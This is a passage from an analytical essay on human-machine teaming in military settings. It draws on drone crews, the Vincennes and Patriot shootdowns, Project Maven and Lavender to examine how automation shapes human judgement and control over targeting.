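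The older phrase "manned-unmanned teaming" often refers to a helicopter crew using a drone. A NATO standard, STANAG 4586, grades what such a crew can do with the drone on five levels. At level 1 they receive its data indirectly, and at level 2 directly. At level 3 they control its sensors, at level 4 they control its flight, and at level 5 they also launch and land it. A drone can therefore be part of the team without doing anything by itself. A higher level here means more human control, unlike on scales of autonomy.

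The people who would serve in such teams may care whether a person or a machine gives the orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines under human direction than with machines that directed people.

### Teaming with a swarm

The teammate is harder to identify when the machine is a swarm, a group of drones without central coordination. Each drone follows fairly simple local rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours, and together they can search an area. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) uses the term "human-swarm teaming" for a swarm combined with its operators and command structure. Longo examines such teams as part of STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that serves both armed forces and emergency services.

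An operator can't deal with many drones one at a time. If each of 40 drones needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator gets four requests a minute and has 15 seconds for each, with no time left to look at the whole search. Operators therefore tend to direct the swarm as a group and watch a combined picture. Longo stresses that software has already filtered, merged and ranked what appears in that picture. If the software ranks a survivor low, the operator may hardly see that person, even though the operator is supposed to be supervising the search.

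STEADFAST also studies adaptive autonomy, in which software estimates the operator's mental state, for instance from brain activity, and adjusts how much the swarm does by itself. A human colleague might also take over a task from someone who is overwhelmed, but would usually say so, and the other person could refuse. When a swarm takes over tasks because its operator is overloaded, the division of work changes just when the operator is least able to check the change. The swarm would come closer to meeting Klein and colleagues' conditions if it announced each change and made it easy to reverse.

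### Handlers and dogs

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes treating the machine as something between a tool and a colleague. He wants people who work with opaque military AI to see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler can't look into a dog's mind, but she has trained with it, knows what distracts it and decides when to let it off the leash.

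Wood prefers this comparison to two others. Some writers liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but that evokes the moral wrong of using children in war and suggests that the weapons are more unpredictable than any acceptable weapon should be. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half horse, but that suggests person and machine are fused, which obscures how much the machine does apart from the person.

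Under Wood's proposal, handlers would be present while engineers train the system, and would try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether it was lawful and safe to use, and afterwards they would help to find out what went wrong. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already says that personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but Wood points out that it does not cover how they should get it.

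The analogy works well for the effects of training. As Wood notes, a retriever trained for hunting will bolt after an object, while a dog trained to help a blind person will fetch the same object with care. Similarly, image software trained mostly on desert footage may do badly in snow, and a handler who had seen the training would know of this risk.

It holds up less well for the handler's "feel", which Wood relies on heavily. A frightened dog flattens its ears, but a program may display a wrong answer exactly as it displays a right one. A long run of successes also proves less than it seems to. A system that fails on average once in 100 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. A handler who has seen 300 successes therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly one in 100, even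 in the same conditions. A software update could suddenly make much of that experience irrelevant.

Wood himself lists several differences between dogs and machines. A dog's mistake is usually limited to that dog, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect every vehicle that runs it. Machines fail because of bad data or enemy jamming, not fear. He also worries that soldiers who become attached to a machine may risk their lives for it, and suggests moving the AI from one vehicle to another so that its handler can accept the loss of the hardware.

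Wood does not think that AI systems are agents, at least not yet, but he wants handlers to view them as collaborators. He thinks people who regard such a system as a simple tool will use it carelessly, while handlers will know that they are in charge and responsible. He may be right, but seeing the system as a collaborator could also make handlers feel less responsible. In the accident experiments by Dawtry and Callan, the label "autonomous robot" slightly increased the blame people put on the machine. Participants were judging other people's accidents, so the result may not carry over to handlers, but it is a reason to test Wood's assumption before building training courses on it.

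### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues compare the machine to a military subordinate. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. An enemy can jam the radio link that continuous oversight needs, and waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that armed forces want from these machines.

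Kate Devitt had introduced the phrase in 2023 for a related idea. She proposed that commanders give autonomous systems instructions in advance, much as patients leave directives about future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and the commander puts him on a driverless ground vehicle. The commander chooses the middle of the three routes it offers, for speed and concealment. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises too far, and must send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, within its limit. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests the commander's approval, detects that the message has not got through, and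 takes the detour. The commander approves it when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

In 2020, Robert Bunker considered whether machines could follow each of six common principles of mission command. He gave a clear yes only for accepting risk, a no for mutual trust, and mixed answers for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues now answer yes for all but mutual trust, with qualifications about understanding and initiative. They rely partly on the story, which is weak support because they decided how it would end.

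The analogy works best for the orders themselves. A machine can readily follow a limit of 5 per cent or an instruction to report if it can measure what they refer to. But by setting such limits, people also control the machine in advance, as they do when they set the search area for a radar-hunting munition. Command and control therefore differ less here than Hepworth and colleagues suggest, unless "control" means watching the machine continuously.

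The analogy is weaker when the orders no longer fit the situation, which is when mission command is most valuable. If the detour had added 40 per cent, the vehicle would have had to decide whether the patient's need for surgery or the unit's need for concealment came first, because the commander had given priority to concealment only within the allowable time. A human subordinate could draw on years of shared training and ordinary knowledge of what people care about. The vehicle might have learned something similar, but otherwise it would need a rule for that case, possibly written by an engineer who had never met the commander.

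Accepting risk is also different for a machine. It can estimate the chance of detection, perhaps better than a tired officer, but the wounded soldier faces the danger and the commander is accountable for the decision. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine that counts accountability among the elements of command.

They also describe how soldiers could misread an autonomous supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers conclude that it has bonded with him, but it follows him because a quirk of its training has made it favour familiar data. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do. Strangers can see from a soldier's rank how much authority he has, but giving a robot a rank might encourage the same mistake that the platoon makes about its supply vehicle. A commander would learn more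 from a certificate listing the tasks the robot has passed and the conditions in which it passed them.

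## What do the crews of drones and air defence systems do?

Hepworth and colleagues had to use a hypothetical driverless vehicle, but crews have flown armed drones since 2001 and run automated air defences for longer. Ethnographers have watched and interviewed some of these crews, official inquiries have reconstructed a few of the worst incidents, and some practitioners have written about their own work. Inquiries usually have the best record of what people saw and said, but they don't cover missions that went well.

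### Remote split

The US Air Force has flown its Predator drones, and the larger Reapers that followed, under an arrangement it calls remote split operations. In *24/7*, the anthropologist Elish (2018) described this arrangement using accident reports, interviews and fourteen months of fieldwork, mainly among officers, contractors and people in the drone industry.

A launch crew, often made up of contractors, launches the drone from an airfield near the war zone over a direct radio link. The crew checks the drone's systems, then hands it over by chat message or telephone to a crew in the United States. From then on the signals travel by satellite and undersea cable, and the round trip adds a delay of about three seconds. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 120 metres in that time, so a pilot in Nevada would see the effect of a correction too late to land safely. The launch crew therefore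 also lands the drone.

The American crew works in a trailer about the size of a shipping container. The pilot flies the aircraft and controls its weapons, while the sensor operator, in the next seat, points the cameras and the laser that guides a missile to its target. A mission coordinator works with them. They communicate by chat and secure telephone with analysts, often in another state, who study the video, military lawyers who assess proposed strikes, and a controller who travels with ground troops and directs their air support.

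Keeping one patrol in the air for 24 hours takes four aircraft and 210 people, according to figures that Elish takes from an Air Force officer's study. Sixty-one of the people work near the war zone and 149 work in the United States. The 210 include 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and 56 intelligence analysts, or four analysts for every pilot. Mindell gives a figure of more than 150 people in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an extract from his 2015 book, and the Defense Science Board's figure was 170. The totals depend partly on which jobs are counted, and even the figure of 210 leaves out the people who build the aircraft and write their software.

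These numbers show that "unmanned" is a poor description, but they don't show that taking the pilot out of the aircraft created all this work. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave or training. A crewed aircraft on the same watch would also need relief crews, mechanics and analysts. The Air Force moved away from "unmanned" in 2010, when, according to a NASA book on accidents, its leaders chose the term "remotely piloted aircraft" to recognise that people are always involved, whatever the level of autonomy.

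Constant watching also wears people out. Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 drone pilots and sensor operators between 2009 and 2011, and 46 per cent of the Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the symptoms were more often linked to long, erratic schedules than to combat exposure. A squadron commander told Elish that his pilots called the job "making the donuts", after an old television advertisement in which a baker drags himself out of bed every morning to do the same work.

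### Building a picture

Drone crews work at a control station with at least six screens, and one pilot told Elish that the station felt like the "worst designed system in history". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul*, Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's departing chief scientist, said the stations were "designed by engineers for engineers", with displays that were hard to read and left operators hunting for information. She thought this was one reason why remotely piloted aircraft had six times as many accidents as crewed ones. By the mid-2000s, reports on Predator accidents attributed them less often to mechanical faults and more often to human error. But almost half of the recent reports also cited problems with the equipment's interface, so accidents attributed to human error could often be attributed to bad design too.

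Crews made up for some of the faults themselves. *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (Cullen, 2011) is an ethnographic and historical study that uses methods from cognitive anthropology, the field of Hutchins's work on the airliner cockpit. Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot, observed Reaper crews in training at a base in New Mexico. Elish, who was not allowed to see training sessions or manuals, relies on him for this part of the work. She notes that he wanted to win respect for drone crews, which may have affected what he chose to emphasise.

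The manufacturer had designed the control station as a self-contained unit, with no way for the crew to talk to other teams on the mission. Crews added voice and chat links, and one commander built relationships with particular units in Afghanistan so that his crews would know what those units were trying to do. Early Predator crews had no proper manuals and learned from one another. They also lost aircraft because their screens did not show when an aircraft was becoming unstable.

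The added links mattered because crews could seldom tell from the video alone what they were seeing. Even on scripted training flights, they would ask what an object on the screen was. They called the job "building a picture", and did it by asking ground commanders, analysts and others who knew things the camera could not show. Reaper crews have no reference for judging whether the men beside a truck are farmers, whereas the airline pilots Hutchins studied could read their landing speeds off a printed card.

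Cullen concludes that the new connections turned the crew from a passive source of data into a team that took part in the fight. That was an achievement, but an official who hears that a mission succeeded may credit the aircraft and overlook the fault that the connections repaired. The connections were also mostly with the crew's own side. Constant contact with American soldiers gave crews a strong sense of being present in the battle, but they knew the Afghans below them only as shapes on a screen.

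### Four hours over Uruzgan

The fullest public record of a drone crew at work comes from a mission that ended in the deaths of civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. The official inquiry is more than 2,000 pages long and includes a transcript of the crew's conversation, which Elish analyses in detail.

Before dawn, the crew of an American gunship saw three vehicles flash their headlights and set off together. A special operations team was about 12 kilometres away, and intelligence staff had overheard calls for fighters to gather. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for several hours. Its crew was in Nevada, the analysts who screened its video were in Florida, and the staff meant to oversee the operation were in Kandahar. The ground commander, who had to decide whether the vehicles were a threat, depended on what all these people told him.

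People classified the passengers by talking to one another, because no software did it. When the Florida screener reported at least one child, the sensor operator swore and demanded a still picture. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, and said that listing a man as a military-aged male "means he's guilty". Later, the description of some passengers changed within a minute or two from children of about twelve to adolescents and then to teenagers. At another point the pilot asked whether an object was a rifle, and the sensor operator answered that it might be just a warm spot where someone had been sitting.

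The pilot and the sensor operator also said they hoped to fire. A helicopter crew eventually fired, after about four hours of surveillance, and stopped when they noticed bright clothing and suspected women were present. The passengers were villagers, among them shopkeepers, students and people seeking medical care. American officials counted 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

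The general who led the inquiry blamed the crew's eagerness to fire, command posts that failed to give the ground commander proper analysis, the decision to attack, and terms that nobody had defined clearly. Officers gave him different definitions of "positive identification", which was supposed to determine whether they could shoot. Elish objects that the inquiry treated the deaths as a lapse in professionalism and so did not question the belief that aerial video shows plain facts. Drawing on the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, she argues that training teaches members of a profession to pick out some features of a scene and name them using shared categories, such as "military-aged male".

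The transcript gives some support to both readings. The screener found children in the same video, so a less eager crew might well have reached a better conclusion. But the picture was so poor that the crew argued about whether the trucks were Jeeps, Toyotas or Fords, and more restraint would not have made it clearer. Four hours of watching did not help much either, because when nobody challenged a guess, the next person who heard it treated it as fact.

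### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had far less time on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system linked its radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded.

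The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, at 10.17 local time, almost half an hour late. The *Vincennes* was then exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Officers had warned that Iranian F-14 fighters might be operating from Bandar Abbas, and somebody in the ship's control room soon called the airliner an F-14.

| What the equipment recorded or received | What the crew took it to mean |
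|---|---|
| An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas and flying towards the ship | A possible attack in support of the gunboats |
| A civilian transponder code | An F-14, because an operator also reported a military code |
| A steady climb | In the last minutes, a descent towards the ship |
| No reply to repeated radio warnings | Hostile intent |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator's equipment questioned any aircraft within a small area that he set, but that area did not follow the airliner, so he was most likely still questioning aircraft at the airport. The airliner's silence also had an innocent explanation. The ship sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and the pilots may not have realised that the warnings on the civilian distress frequency were meant for them.

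The reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain. A small display showed its altitude as a number but not whether it was climbing or descending. Crew members had to remember each reading and compare it with the next, while men around them shouted and the ship heeled in a sharp turn. Fogarty attributed the reports to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously fitted the data to it. Later analysts have pointed to a change in the airliner's track number. The *Vincennes* first tracked it as 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131, and the network gave 4474 to an American aircraft far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the wrong aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings do not prove it.

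Fogarty found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Somebody had suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had acknowledged the remark. He held fire for a time as the aircraft approached, then turned the key that authorised the launch. The missiles left the ship just over seven minutes after the airliner took off.

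A human was in the loop, and the machine's radar data were accurate. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, which tracked the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat. His crew were not in the gunfight, which suggests that the situation on board the *Vincennes* mattered as much as the displays. Still, an arrow on the display showing that the aircraft was climbing might have given somebody on the *Vincennes* a reason to contradict the reports that it was descending.

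### A minute in a Patriot battery

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from the ship's computer. In 2003, by contrast, crews of the American Patriot air defence system accepted an incorrect classification from the computer.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with two or three soldiers. The computer compares the speed, height and path of each object the radar detects with stored criteria, then displays a symbol for an aircraft or a kind of missile. In automatic mode, the system can engage missiles unless the operators stop it, because they may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile.

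On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading for their own radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's equipment for answering the identification query had probably failed. The battery lacked one set of the codes it needed, and its main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their picture of the airspace with anyone else's. The stored criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, which made them too broad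 for a war against Iraq. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The decision to fire was correct under the crew's own rules.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018), partly from an interview with the psychologist John Hawley. After the loss of the Tornado, the crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When the missile appeared on the display, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it needed only a ready launcher and a target to fire. If Scharre's account is right,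 a person took the last step before the launch without deciding to fire.

Hawley, who had studied Patriot crews for the US Army since the system's early years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army automated the system without working out what the operators would have to do. One general described their work as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The Army trained crews in routine drills, in which the right response was usually to go along with the computer, and moved experienced people on to other jobs. The Army had found in its own tests years earlier that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn to look for the problem.

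Trusting the computer was so dangerous here partly because coalition aircraft far outnumbered ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board review counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the main phase of the war, and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for every nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would be false. At one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, or more than four out of five. A computer could therefore classify 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly and still be wrong most of the times it displays a missile. Soldiers learn to expect that a missile symbol is usually right when they train in drills where almost every symbol stands for a real missile.

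Like Bainbridge, Hawley wants more training for the people who supervise automation. He recommends teaching crews to question the system and giving them enough time in the job to become experts. But even an expert would need other information to check the symbol against, and the crew who shot down the Tornado had little except an electronic query that went unanswered.

### How a small role became normal

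In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features and examined four well-known disasters: the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Patriot shootings, and the downing of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

They argue that operators exercise meaningful control only if they understand how the system works and what is happening around it, and have time to scrutinise the targets it proposes. Several decades of automation have left operators with less of this understanding and less time. They now mostly monitor a process that is too fast and complex for them, and approve its results. Armed forces established what counts as an acceptable amount of human control by buying the systems, writing procedures and running drills, without any government announcing it as a policy.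 When diplomats later began to debate autonomous weapons, they mostly treated air defences as unproblematic because these had a human in or on the loop.

The exemption for local defence in the Pentagon's directive fits this argument, but there is also a good reason for it. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a crew that stops to deliberate will die, and very few critics want sailors to aim the ship's defensive guns by hand. Bode and Watts study accidents, which show how control fails but not how often. Patriot also engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, apparently successfully.

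Their argument is stronger when a rule meant for exceptional cases is applied more widely. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado applied a rule for fast missiles to an aircraft returning to land. The missile operators who destroyed the airliners over Ukraine and Iran do not seem to have been under the control of an automatic system, so these cases are better examples of poor information and haste than of automation.

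### Judging a surprise

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. The test pilot Greg Search, who supervised one of them, gives a first-hand account in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (War on the Rocks, 2026). He writes that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler", a comparison that Wood also recommends.

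On its first live flight, the program's shared autonomy software had to hold a height and a speed inside an area on a map. An ordinary autopilot could do this by following fixed rules, but the new software had to work out for itself which way to turn at the boundary. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he stepped in and ordered a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision.

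Search concludes from the episode that operators need a manual, not tied to any one aircraft, that teaches them to judge whether unexpected behaviour is a good solution or a malfunction. Pilots learn to treat such behaviour as a malfunction, and he thinks that habit would defeat the purpose of the new software, which is to find solutions that people did not think of. The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software. For a program trained to support troops inside a rectangular area, for instance, a bombing mission may be easier than the same support mission inside an area of another shape. The manual would also state risks as probabilities and take into account how much attention the operator can spare.

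His proposal can be put as a comparison of harms. Suppose a surprising move is a fault with probability *p*. Overriding it makes sense when *p* times the harm of letting a fault run is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of cancelling a good move. On a test flight over California, a collision might be 99 times as bad as a wasted manoeuvre, and the pilot should then step in whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. In combat, cancelling a good move might lead to the loss of a fighter and its pilot. If the two harms are equal, he should step in only when a fault is more likely than not, so he could be right to allow a turn that he should override on a test flight.

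*p* is hard to find in combat. Test crews had an expert on call and could fly the same pattern again, but a fighter pilot has a few seconds and faces an enemy who is trying to create situations that nobody has tested. The Patriot crews Hawley describes trusted their system too readily, while Search fears that pilots will trust theirs too little. Both men want operators to judge each case on its merits. That is a reasonable aim, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and could not do it.

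Workload is the other problem. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to control an MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for the new aircraft. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a vice president of General Atomics, which makes the drone, admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. A test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with software on the F-22 itself.

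In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's new drones. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave broad instructions while the software worked out the manoeuvres. The Air Force plans to have 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032, but the pilot directed only one. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated tasks the drone carried out. Nobody outside the program can tell how much of the pilot's attention it took up, or what he would have had to neglect if he had been directing four.

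### Ukraine

Ukrainian crews have had more practice with small armed drones than almost anyone else, though most public accounts of their work come from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who all have reasons to make it look good. A crew for a first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through goggles, typically has three or four members. One flies the drone, another watches the wider scene through a second drone or handles the navigation, and another prepares the explosives. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, who interview Ukrainian units for the London research institute RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

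Many drone attacks fail near the end, when jamming gets stronger or the drone drops so low that hills and buildings block its radio signal. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot finds the target, flies towards it and marks it on the screen from several hundred metres away. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target, with or without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that such aids could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

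If 15 per cent of drones hit, a crew needs about seven drones for each hit, and an aid that raises the rate to 75 per cent cuts that to fewer than two. The gain looks smaller from Watling and Reynolds's starting point, where 30 per cent already get through, because the aid then cuts the number from a little over three to fewer than two. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled comparison, and crews probably use the better equipment on the targets that matter most.

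The software takes over only a short part of the pilot's work. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. But if the link is dead, the pilot cannot call off the attack during that time, even if a soldier raises his hands. Both armies have also adopted drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed and lets the pilot see and steer until impact. However, the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Crews facing jamming may thus either let software finish the attack or use a fibre to keep the pilot in control.

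Ground robots depend on their operators even more. Ukrainian units use them mostly to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded, usually by remote control. In December 2024, a National Guard brigade reported an attack on Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones, with no infantry. But people drove the robots. Drivers see the ground through a camera at knee height, so they usually need someone else to fly a drone overhead and warn them of craters, wire and the enemy.

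Independent field studies of army units with robots seem to be scarce, and armies run most of the trials themselves. When the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles with soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, each robot needed two people in another armoured vehicle, one to drive it and one to work its sensors and weapon. That is not many fewer people than a small crewed vehicle needs. Ukrainian units have reason to accept the extra work because robots keep soldiers out of danger. Two soldiers carrying ammunition to a forward trench may be killed on the way. A driver, a drone pilot and a mechanic can instead send it by robot from a cellar several kilometres back, where they are not at risk if the robot hits a mine.

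## What happens to human judgement when software proposes the targets?

The drone crew over Uruzgan had no software to classify the people in the vehicles, so the crew and analysts in another state argued over who they were. Armed forces now give part of that work to decision-support systems, which gather information, rank options or recommend actions, and leave the formal decision to a person. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of these systems. A descriptive system might put data from many sensors on one map, a predictive one might estimate where a convoy will be in an hour, and a prescriptive one might recommend attacking it.

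### How a truck becomes a target

The best-documented American example is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in April 2017. Its first task was to label objects in drone video automatically. Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* collects much of what was public about the project by 2020. Her account, along with a hypothetical example involving a pickup truck, shows where people's choices enter the process.

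A truck appears in the data only if somebody has sent a drone over its road. Commanders tend to send drones where they already expect the enemy, so they may have hundreds of hours of video from one district and none from the next. Maven's developers trained their software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said that staff first had to clean up the video and find "the juicy parts where there's activity". Selecting these parts saved work, but it probably made quiet scenes rarer in the training examples than in ordinary surveillance. When the developers tried the software in its trial area, differences between the area and the archived video caused problems, and they had to revise it.

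People then labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories. People also chose the categories, and the Pentagon has not published the list. Suchman asks what would make a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project. A picture can show that a vehicle is a pickup truck, but usually not its owner's allegiance. A label that includes allegiance therefore has to come from other intelligence or from a guess, and a program trained on the labels cannot distinguish the two.

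Next, the program gives each vehicle a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough for the program to mark it. In an invented example, 1,000 trucks cross a district in a day and 20 of them carry weapons. With a low threshold, the program marks 18 of the armed trucks and 100 of the others, so fewer than one in six marked trucks is armed. With a high threshold, it marks 10 armed trucks and 10 others. Half of the marked trucks are then armed, but the program misses the other 10 armed trucks. The choice of threshold depends on how bad it is to miss an armed truck compared with suspecting an unarmed one, and more video can't answer that question.

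Ranking the marked trucks requires a view of what is suspicious. Suchman quotes Edwin Tse of the defence company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look the same, enemies become visible by their actions, and that motion is the first sign of activity. A system built on this idea learns the normal pattern of movement and ranks departures from it. People decide how long to watch before calling a pattern normal. If they watch for a month in winter, summer harvest traffic may look like preparation for an attack.

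The designers also choose what an officer sees when the system recommends a target. Bode points out that such outputs usually lack the context people need to understand human behaviour. For example, a screen might display "hostile vehicle, 87 per cent" without showing that the driver is a baker who starts work at three in the morning.

Finally, a person approves or refuses the proposed target. Commanders decide who that person is, how long she has, what she must check and whether she must justify a refusal. If she can approve by pressing one key but has to write a paragraph to refuse, she will probably approve more often, however good or bad the software is.

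### From video labels to the war with Iran

Google began work on Maven in late 2017. After the press reported Google's involvement in March 2018, many of its employees protested, and in June the company said it would not renew its contract. Suchman was among the academics who supported the protest. The data analytics company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril later took on work for the project. The Pentagon withheld all 5,000 documents about Google's part in the project, so it is hard to know more about those years.

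The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines image recognition with data from other sources. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff, and that the system cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is 100 times 20, the two claims may rest on the same comparison. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. The paper takes its account of the 18th Airborne Corps from a study at Georgetown University, where Kahn works, and its account of the Iran war from a Bloomberg report.

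These accounts give most of the military reasons for using such software. Drones and satellites produce more data than people can review, and analysts who watch video for hours miss things. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare a new image with thousands of old ones. Bode adds that the British and Japanese armed forces struggle to recruit and keep staff, and see AI as a way to manage with fewer people. Some attacks are also possible only if they happen quickly, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone in half an hour.

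The argument that software reduces error is also plausible, but the figures for Maven cover only time and staff, not how often the system identified targets correctly. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew they say rejected the ship's correct identification of an airliner. According to the US Navy's inquiry, however, the crew misread accurate data.

Using fewer staff also affects how much attention each target can get. Suppose a targeting cell must review 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift. Two thousand people could spend an average of 120 person-hours on each, while 20 people could spend 72 person-minutes. Much of the difference is work that software now does, such as copying coordinates between systems, so the officers may have as long to think as before. But if commanders respond to the extra speed by asking for 2,000 targets per shift, the average with 20 people falls to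 about seven minutes.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the program's identifications was wrong.

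The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the claim about seconds is probably incorrect. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted.

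Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its records of approvals and refusals. If the officers are right, the check only confirmed that a target was a man, so it could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man listed by mistake. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people still exercised judgement, but much of it went into setting a level of confidence for thousands of names at once. A commander who accepts an error rate of one in ten, for example, is exercising judgement without looking at any of the people affected.

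### Hitting a target and identifying it

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians. In her 2016 briefing on autonomous weapons, Suchman argued that this takes situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the person who has to act. A camera may detect a human being, but applying the law also requires recognising whether that person is wounded or trying to surrender. Many fighters wear no uniform and work hard to defy their enemy's expectations. Face recognition helps only if the person is already in a database. Suchman concluded that nobody can specify in advance everything such a judgement depends on.

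The argument does not rule out decision-support systems, because a person can supply the awareness that the software lacks. But it implies that the person needs the means to use her own judgement. Suchman warned that pairing people with machines helps only if the design leaves people enough time to assess the situation. The officer also needs information from outside the system. If she sees only the picture and the score that led to the recommendation, she can do little more than repeat the program's judgement.

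Suchman's later article separates two things that "accuracy" can mean. A missile is precise if it hits the point somebody aimed at, whether or not that point was a lawful target. Better guidance improves precision but doesn't help determine whether the target is lawful. If missiles hit their aim point 95 per cent of the time and, independently, the identification is right 70 per cent of the time, about 67 per cent of attacks hit a correctly identified target. Perfect missiles would raise that only to 70 per cent, and they would also hit every wrongly identified target.

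She supports the distinction with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015:

| Category | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-profile targets | 52 | 1.6% |
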